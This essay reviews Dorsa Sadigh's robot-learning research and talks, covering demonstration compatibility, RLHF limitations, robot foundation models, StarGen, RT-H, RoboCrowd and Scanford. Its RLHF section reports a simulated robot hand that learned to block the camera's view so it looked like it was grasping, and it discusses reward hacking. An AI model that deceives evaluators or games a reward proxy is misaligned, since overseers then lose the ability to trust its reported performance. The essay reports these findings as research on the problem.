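People also perform the same task in different ways, which causes trouble for robots learning from their demonstrations even if they all want the same result. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one person moves a robot arm across the table and then down to pick up a nut, while another moves it down and then across. Either way works, but a policy trained mostly on demonstrations of the first kind, with a few of the second added, may start one way, switch to the other and fail.

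The slides illustrate this with two of the researchers, Kanishk and Sidd. A policy trained on Kanishk's demonstrations succeeds 14 percent of the time, and adding Sidd's cuts this to 7 percent. The closest match to these figures in the paper is a simulated task of placing a round nut on a peg. Success fell from 13.3 to 7.3 percent when the researchers added ten demonstrations from the least compatible operator to the original thirty. More data from the original operator raised the success rate to 26.7 percent, so the drop came from the style of the new demonstrations.

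Gandhi and colleagues scored each step of a new demonstration by comparing the person's action with the one the existing policy would have taken:

compatibility = 1 − min((difference between the actions)² / λ, 1).

The formula applies only in situations familiar to the policy. In unfamiliar ones, every action scores 1, because any demonstration there can help the policy. For the nut task, λ was 0.35, so a squared difference of 0.07 gives a score of 0.8, and a difference of 0.35 or more gives 0. A screen showed people green or red as they worked. If more than 5 percent of a demonstration's steps scored 0, the system rejected it and showed its worst moments next to a better example.

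The 30 and 85 percent success rates on the slides come from a real robot arm that slid a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The original policy, which is not on the slides, succeeded 60 percent of the time. Adding five unguided demonstrations from a new person lowered the average to 30 percent, while adding five guided ones raised it to 85. But there were only four participants, and each gave the unguided demonstrations first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The simulated nut task is a fairer test, because the researchers randomly assigned 16 people to one condition or the other. The gain there was much smaller, with averages of 9.6 percent without guidance and 15.7 percent with it.

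Sadigh presents this as transparency, in which the robot shows people what it can use so that they teach it better. The guidance also pushes everyone toward the habits of whoever taught first. Gandhi and colleagues admit this, giving the example of a robot that first learned to pour cereal before milk and would steer every later teacher to do the same, whatever they preferred. The researchers chose tasks where the method doesn't matter, but a robot can't determine from the demonstrations alone whether someone's way of doing things is an accident or a preference.

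### The limits of human feedback

Sadigh was also one of 32 people who wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a long list of reasons for caution about the method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's judgments and then trains an AI system to score well on it. The paper deals mainly with chatbots, but many of its points apply equally to robots. It separates problems that better engineering could solve from "fundamental" ones that would remain in any version of RLHF.

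One problem is that people can judge only what they see. In an experiment the paper describes, evaluators watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which made it look as if it was grasping. The paper classes this problem as solvable, presumably because better views would help. It classes the broader problem, that people can be misled at all, as fundamental, because training rewards whatever wins approval.

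Comparisons also don't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose someone always values option A at 1. Option B is worth 10 to her, but she notices its value only 40 percent of the time and otherwise values it at 0. She will choose A in 60 percent of comparisons, even though she values B four times as much on average.

The objection most relevant to Sadigh's talks is that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. In the studies Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63 to 77 percent of the time. Current methods treat such disagreement as noise, so the reward function reflects the majority's preferences. The noisily rational model would do the same if it pooled answers from many people, because someone with unusual tastes would look like someone who makes many mistakes. Earlier work by Bıyık and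 Sadigh had found distinct clusters in people's feedback.

Language models solve only some of these problems. They don't get bored, and a separate prompt for each user avoids averaging everyone's preferences together. But a language model's judgment is still a stand-in for what the user wants. Casper and colleagues expect an agent trained hard on any imperfect stand-in to find ways to score well without doing what people intended. Replacing the human judge with a language model does not remove this risk, known as reward hacking.

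### Foundation models for robots

The second half of the CDC abstract moves from judging behavior to learning from recorded data. Its main example is Voltron, which Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2023) describe in *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics*. Voltron learns to interpret images from captioned videos of people doing everyday things, such as peeling a carrot. During training, the network learns about shapes and positions by filling in hidden parts of the images, using the caption as a clue. In one version, it also writes the caption itself half of the time, which teaches it what is happening in the video.

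Voltron beat two earlier methods that were retrained on the same videos, on five kinds of robotics problem. No single version was best at everything, though, and Karamcheti and colleagues say there is "not yet a silver bullet". Writing captions helped it judge what a person was trying to do but made it worse at some control tasks. The people in the videos only provide data; they don't answer questions or teach a particular robot.

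Sadigh set out the case against this approach, and called that case "maybe a compelling one", in her slides for a CDC panel, *Foundation Models for Robotics* (2023). Controlling a robot is much harder than predicting the next word. Earlier pretrained vision models had reached only 40 to 50 percent success on simple control tasks and showed no real sign of combining old skills in new ways. Because the physical world is continuous, covering it might take infinite data. Language models could plan a robot's tasks, but roboticists already knew how to plan tasks, and planning may not have been the bottleneck.

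On the slides, she replies "Let's Give Foundation Models a Chance" and then asks how to build them, how to use them and what to be careful about. The slides contain no direct answer to the objections. Voltron is some evidence that pretrained vision could improve, but it doesn't show how much data a robot would need.

On whether to curate the training data, she wrote, "Dorsa thinks yes, but not everyone agrees". The nut experiment supports her, since ten badly matched demonstrations halved a policy's success. She ends the slides by asking what the equivalent of GPT-3's bias would be in a foundation model for robots, but doesn't answer. Gandhi's study suggests one possible answer. Curators who keep only the demonstrations that match the first teacher's may discard other people's ways of doing things as errors. This does little harm when a robot is sliding an egg onto a plate. It could matter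 more for a robot that feeds people, another project in Sadigh's class slides, because a movement that suits one person may be uncomfortable or unsafe for another.

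## Talks of 2025 and 2026: general-purpose robots that people can steer

In spring 2025, Sadigh and two Stanford colleagues, Karen Liu and Allison Okamura, organized a conference called "Robotics in a Human-Centered World". In her slides for the 2023 CDC panel, she had listed reasons to doubt that foundation models would help much with controlling robots. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI (2025), she said the field was "finally at a stage" where researchers could think about how these models might influence physical robots, and she credited better hardware.

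Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT and co-founder of Robust AI, was more skeptical. He told the conference that users will reject a robot that looks more capable than it is, which is a particular problem for humanoids. He said they will also reject one that intervenes unnecessarily or undermines their agency. He expected that turning a laboratory demonstration into something reliable and affordable would take at least a decade of steady improvement.

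Other speakers asked what the robots would be for. Maja Matarić, of the University of Southern California and Google DeepMind, said people accept a machine that solves a problem they have. Andrea Thomaz, whose company makes hospital robots, said her biggest competitor was the way people already do things without robots.

### Measuring how general a robot is

That June, at the robotics conference RSS, Sadigh gave a talk called "From Dirt to Data: How Gardening Taught me about Generalist Robot Policies". A generalist robot policy is a single policy meant to handle many tasks, places and sometimes robot bodies. The abstract, in *Early Career Spotlight*, compares building such a policy to growing a backyard garden. It compares the search for the right algorithms and data to pollinating plants by hand with a paintbrush.

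The first project in the abstract is StarGen, a system for classifying the ways in which a robot can generalize. Researchers usually pick their own tests, which makes it hard to tell whose robot is more general. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, start from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and change one thing at a time. They call a change:

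- visual if the robot's first camera image is different, for example because the plate is another color;
- semantic if the instruction is different, for example "put the orange object on the plate";
- behavioral if the robot has to move differently, for example because the carrot is heavier.

A change can have more than one label. Moving the carrot, for instance, alters both the image and the movement the robot needs. The three labels can combine in seven ways, which Gao and colleagues divide into 22 finer "axes".

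They first tested three openly available vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models further trained to control a robot. Each model attempted four tasks at a toy kitchen sink and 55 variations on them, five times each, making 885 trials in all. The models struggled with most kinds of change. They handled purely visual changes better than changes that required new movements, though moving the camera still caused problems. These results come from the version published in January 2026, so Sadigh may have shown different ones.

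The robot models were also mostly weak on semantic changes, even though each is built on a language model. A larger language model did not clearly help. In a comparison of two robot models that differed mainly in their language model, the one with 7 billion language-model parameters succeeded in 35 percent of the semantic tests and the one with 0.5 billion in 18 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Training on far more robot data helped with changes that affected both image and movement, raising success from 22 to 48 percent (p = 0.028).

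Gao and colleagues suggest that weak semantic generalization matters less if a separate program gives the robot a limited set of instructions. But it is a serious problem for robots that people steer in their own words.

### Correcting a robot with a phrase

The second project, RT-H, makes a robot easier to steer by adding a step between the instruction and the movement. Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, trained a robot to choose a short phrase, such as "move arm forward", and then to work out the exact movement from that phrase. They write the policy as a product of two parts:

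π(a, z | o, g) = πh(z | o, g) × πl(a | o, g, z).

Here o is the camera image, g the task, z the phrase and a the movement. The first part chooses the phrase, and the second part turns it into movement. Since the second part takes z as an input, a person can replace the phrase without changing anything else.

A program generated the phrases for the 100,000 training demonstrations from the robot's motion at each moment. It listed the largest movements in order of size, as in "move arm forward and close gripper". This produced more than 2,500 different phrases, which help because very different tasks share them. The instructions "pick coke can" and "pour cup" have little in common, but both tasks begin with reaching for something and grasping it.

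On eight difficult kitchen tasks, with ten trials each, RT-H succeeded 40 percent of the time. RT-2, an earlier model that goes straight from instruction to movement, succeeded 25 percent of the time. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number, so the language itself was useful, not just the extra step.

If the gripper starts to close too early, a person can type "move arm forward", and the robot uses the scene to work out the direction and speed. RT-H succeeded almost every time when someone corrected it this way. The researchers then collected 30 successful corrected episodes per task and trained the robot to choose the corrected phrases itself. Its success rate without help rose from 40 to 63 percent. RT-2's success rate fell from 25 to 13 percent after training on the same number of remote-control corrections. Belkhale and colleagues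 suspect that these corrections looked too different from RT-2's earlier training data, and that one round with so few episodes was not enough. More data might therefore narrow the gap.

Correcting a robot with phrases works only as well as the robot can follow them. If the robot overshoots a bowl every time someone types "move arm left", remote control may be quicker.

It is also unclear what the robot should conclude from a correction. In one demonstration, the researchers had RT-H pull a napkin from its dispenser "right and down" and then "up and backward", and it succeeded both ways. A user could easily prefer one of these. But people made most of the training corrections to prevent or repair failures, and the training produced one policy for everyone. A user can impose a preference on RT-H in the moment, but RT-H has no way to learn that this particular user holds it.

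### Paying for demonstrations with candy

In the part of the talk about data, Sadigh discussed *RoboCrowd*, which collects demonstrations from the public. Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot near a university café for two weeks. Passers-by moved a pair of small arms by hand, and the robot's arms copied them. In all, 231 people took part and recorded 817 episodes.

The researchers tested three incentives. The first was candy, which people could keep if they got the robot to pick it up. They spent twice as long on Hi-Chews as on Tootsie Rolls, which a separate survey had found less popular. The second was interest in the task. When the same candy was available from an open bin and from a closed Ziploc bag, people spent about four times as long on the bag, which was much harder. The third was a leaderboard. People who looked at it gave more demonstrations (p < 0.001)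 and better ones (p < 0.05), but this doesn't show that the leaderboard motivated them, since keen users may be more likely to check their scores.

More than a third of the time, people ignored the set tasks and played, for example by trying to unwrap the candy. The table shows how useful the remaining data was. "Mixed" policies were trained on demonstrations from both the public and experts. "Mixed, then expert" policies were trained the same way, then on expert demonstrations alone.

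| Task | Expert only | Mixed | Mixed, then expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up Hi-Chew | 37.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Pick up Tootsie Roll | 42.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Pick up Hershey's Kiss | 20% | 32.5% | 35% |
| Pick up Hi-Chew, second scene | 20% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Dispense jelly beans (score out of 100) | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Take Hi-Chew from closed bag (score out of 100) | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

Simply adding the public's data made four of the six policies worse. After the final round of expert training, four were better than the expert-only policies, one was about the same and the jelly-bean policy was still much worse. Mirchandani and colleagues note that people's demonstrations of that task were especially varied. The results support Sadigh's 2023 view that robot data needs curating.

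The experiment measured people's preferences only about candy and which task was more fun, and no one asked them how the robot should behave.

### What "steerable and interactive" means

The talk's last subject was Gemini Robotics, a system from Google DeepMind, where Sadigh also works. She wrote in her abstract that the system has "steerable and interactive capabilities" but did not define the terms. She used them again in the title of another talk, "Steerable and Interactive Robots in the Era of Large Model", listed for June 25 at an RSS workshop on generative models and human-robot interaction. The program has no abstract for it.

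Judging by RT-H, she probably meant that a robot is steerable if a person can change what it is doing, or how, without retraining it, and interactive if the person and the robot can keep responding to each other during the task. Both properties partly address Brooks's worry about agency, since a person who can redirect a robot has more control than one who can only start it.

The StarGen paper includes some evidence on the first of these. Gao and colleagues compared three models on a two-armed robot, using test conditions from *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the system's technical report. The tasks included folding a dress and tightening the cap of a water bottle. Gemini Robotics On-Device, a related model, consistently did best. For example, it could follow instructions translated into a new language, which the other two almost completely failed to do.

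This is encouraging after the open models did poorly with reworded instructions, but the evidence is limited. The researchers ran 390 trials across three models and 85 conditions, or fewer than two per model for each condition. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, and both the winning model and the robot data were proprietary, so outsiders would find the comparison hard to repeat. The tests also fixed each instruction in advance, so they measure how well a robot understands what someone wants at the start, but not how well it responds when she changes her mind halfway through.

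### Did preferences disappear?

Sadigh's 2023 abstracts discussed human preferences, reward design, value alignment and bounded rationality. None of these terms appears in the abstract of "From Dirt to Data". Foundation models and language remain, but where she presented language models in 2023 as a source of information about what people want, in 2025 language connects what a robot sees to how it moves. Other "intermediate representations", such as boxes drawn around objects and traces of a planned path, serve the same purpose. People's roles are now to provide demonstrations, give instructions and correct mistakes.

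Three papers from Sadigh's laboratory, ILIAD, show that the group was still studying preferences, although the word was appearing in fewer of its titles. ILIAD lists three papers from 2024 with "preference" in the title, one from 2025 and none from 2026. Titles can mislead, and a single abstract for a talk about generalist policies is also weak evidence that she had lost interest in the subject.

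The 2025 paper is the closest to her early work. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) wanted to let people adjust how a small four-legged robot walks. Most people can't describe the difference between a trot and a pace, but they can say which of two walks looks happier. As in 2017, the difficulty was the number of questions people had to answer.

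Five numbers describe each walk: speed, body tilt and one for each of three gaits. When a user asks for a "happy" walk, for example, GPT-4 proposes several sets of numbers, the robot demonstrates them and the user ranks the walks. Ranking four walks gives six pairwise comparisons. An algorithm then finds the five numbers that best explain those comparisons, using the same logistic formula as Sadigh's early preference model. The robot can use the result immediately because its policy was trained on the whole range of walks.

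In simulation, the researchers compared the learned numbers with an expert's settings for five emotions, and a program that knew those settings ranked the walks. The mean squared error was 0.223 for the combined method, 0.455 when the program ranked randomly generated walks instead of the language model's proposals, and 0.821 for the language model alone. The combined method needed as few as four queries. In user studies, people preferred its walks 76 percent of the time. The language model supplies the examples and the user judges them, a reversal of their roles in the group's 2023 negotiation experiment.

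*ProVox* (2025) personalizes a robot that works alongside someone. The user tells a language model her goals and how she expects the robot to behave, and the system then suggests helpful actions before she asks. Human-robot pairs finished their tasks 38.7 percent faster than with earlier systems, with 31.9 percent less burden on the user, and users rated the robot as more helpful and trustworthy. The system learns preferences only from language, not from gestures or physical demonstrations, and its language model cannot see the scene.

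The third paper returns to robots that influence people. In *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?*, Du, Grannen and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot called Snoopie set the pace for runners. For the first 30 seconds, the robot adapts to the runner, speeding up if she gains on it and slowing down if she falls behind, to estimate her comfortable speed. It then sets the pace, alternating between 0.5 meters per second above that speed and 0.5 below.

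Ten people did separate runs with the robot, with an Apple Watch that showed their speed, and with no device. They kept to the target pace 60.6 percent more accurately with the robot than with the watch, and the effect of the pacing method on accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.013). Their speed was 45.9 percent more consistent, but that result was not significant. They rated the robot as more fun, helpful and trustworthy, and some described it as company.

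Du and colleagues attribute the advantage to the robot's physical presence. Some of it may come from not having to look at a screen, since several runners complained about checking the watch. A watch that gave its cues by sound or vibration would have been a fairer comparison. There is little evidence about longer use. One man ran a total of 11 kilometers with the robot over five sessions. After the first session, he found it slightly less fun but was a little more willing to use it again.

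Snoopie changes what people do, as the air hockey robot was meant to, but the runner has chosen the goal and partly set it herself. That makes its influence much easier to defend. However, Snoopie stops adjusting to her speed once the intervals begin, so a runner who tires has to drop behind or stop.

### Where the data comes from next

In other recent papers, the group continues to look for cheaper ways to collect data. *RoboCade* (Mirchandani, Tang and colleagues, 2025) moves the RoboCrowd idea online and replaces the candy with games. Players control a real robot arm remotely with a low-cost controller and earn points and badges. The games involve skills that useful tasks also need. In one, players scan toy groceries against a receipt, which is meant to help a robot learn to scan a small bottle of glue.

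Adding 200 game demonstrations to the ordinary training data raised success at scanning the bottle by 56 percentage points. Success at tidying a desk rose from 12 to 28 percent, and success at packing a box rose by 16 points. The comparison policies were trained on only the 80 or 150 ordinary demonstrations, so the results show that game data helps, but not that it is as good as the same amount of ordinary data.

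In a separate study, 18 beginners found the game version 24 percent more enjoyable and 27 percent more intuitive than a plain remote-control screen. The game's moving three-dimensional view, which the plain version lacked, may explain part of the difference in intuitiveness. Each session lasted an hour at most, and Mirchandani and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether people would keep playing for weeks. That question is important because the system relies on players' enjoyment instead of paying them. The researchers also say that players should know how their data is used, which matters more when the work looks like a game.

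Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, had a robot collect training data while doing a job. Their robot, Scanford, spent ten days photographing shelves in Stanford's East Asia Library. A vision-language model read the titles and call numbers on the books' spines. A program then checked the model's readings against the library's catalog and kept 5,019 of 8,232 images, which the researchers used to train the model further. The model's accuracy on a separate set of 71 shelf images rose from 32.4 to 71.8 percent. It also got better at reading difficult text outside the library, from 24.8 to 46.6 percent in English and from 30.8 to 38 percent in Chinese.

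No one had to label the images by hand, but the method depended on librarians' existing catalog of the books. It would be harder to use in a home, where there is no list of correct answers. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,352 images, so collecting more of the same soon stopped helping.

The robot scanned 2,103 shelves, which librarians estimated would have taken them 18.7 hours. People had to step in 26 times, for less than five minutes each time, which adds up to a little over two hours at most. That is a real saving, though it doesn't count the time spent building and setting up the system.

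Grannen and colleagues' recommendations for similar projects include "stakeholder alignment", which means choosing jobs that directly help the people around the robot as well as producing useful training data. In Sadigh's earlier talks, a robot achieved alignment by learning a person's objective, whereas here the researchers do the aligning when they decide what the robot will be for, before it starts work.
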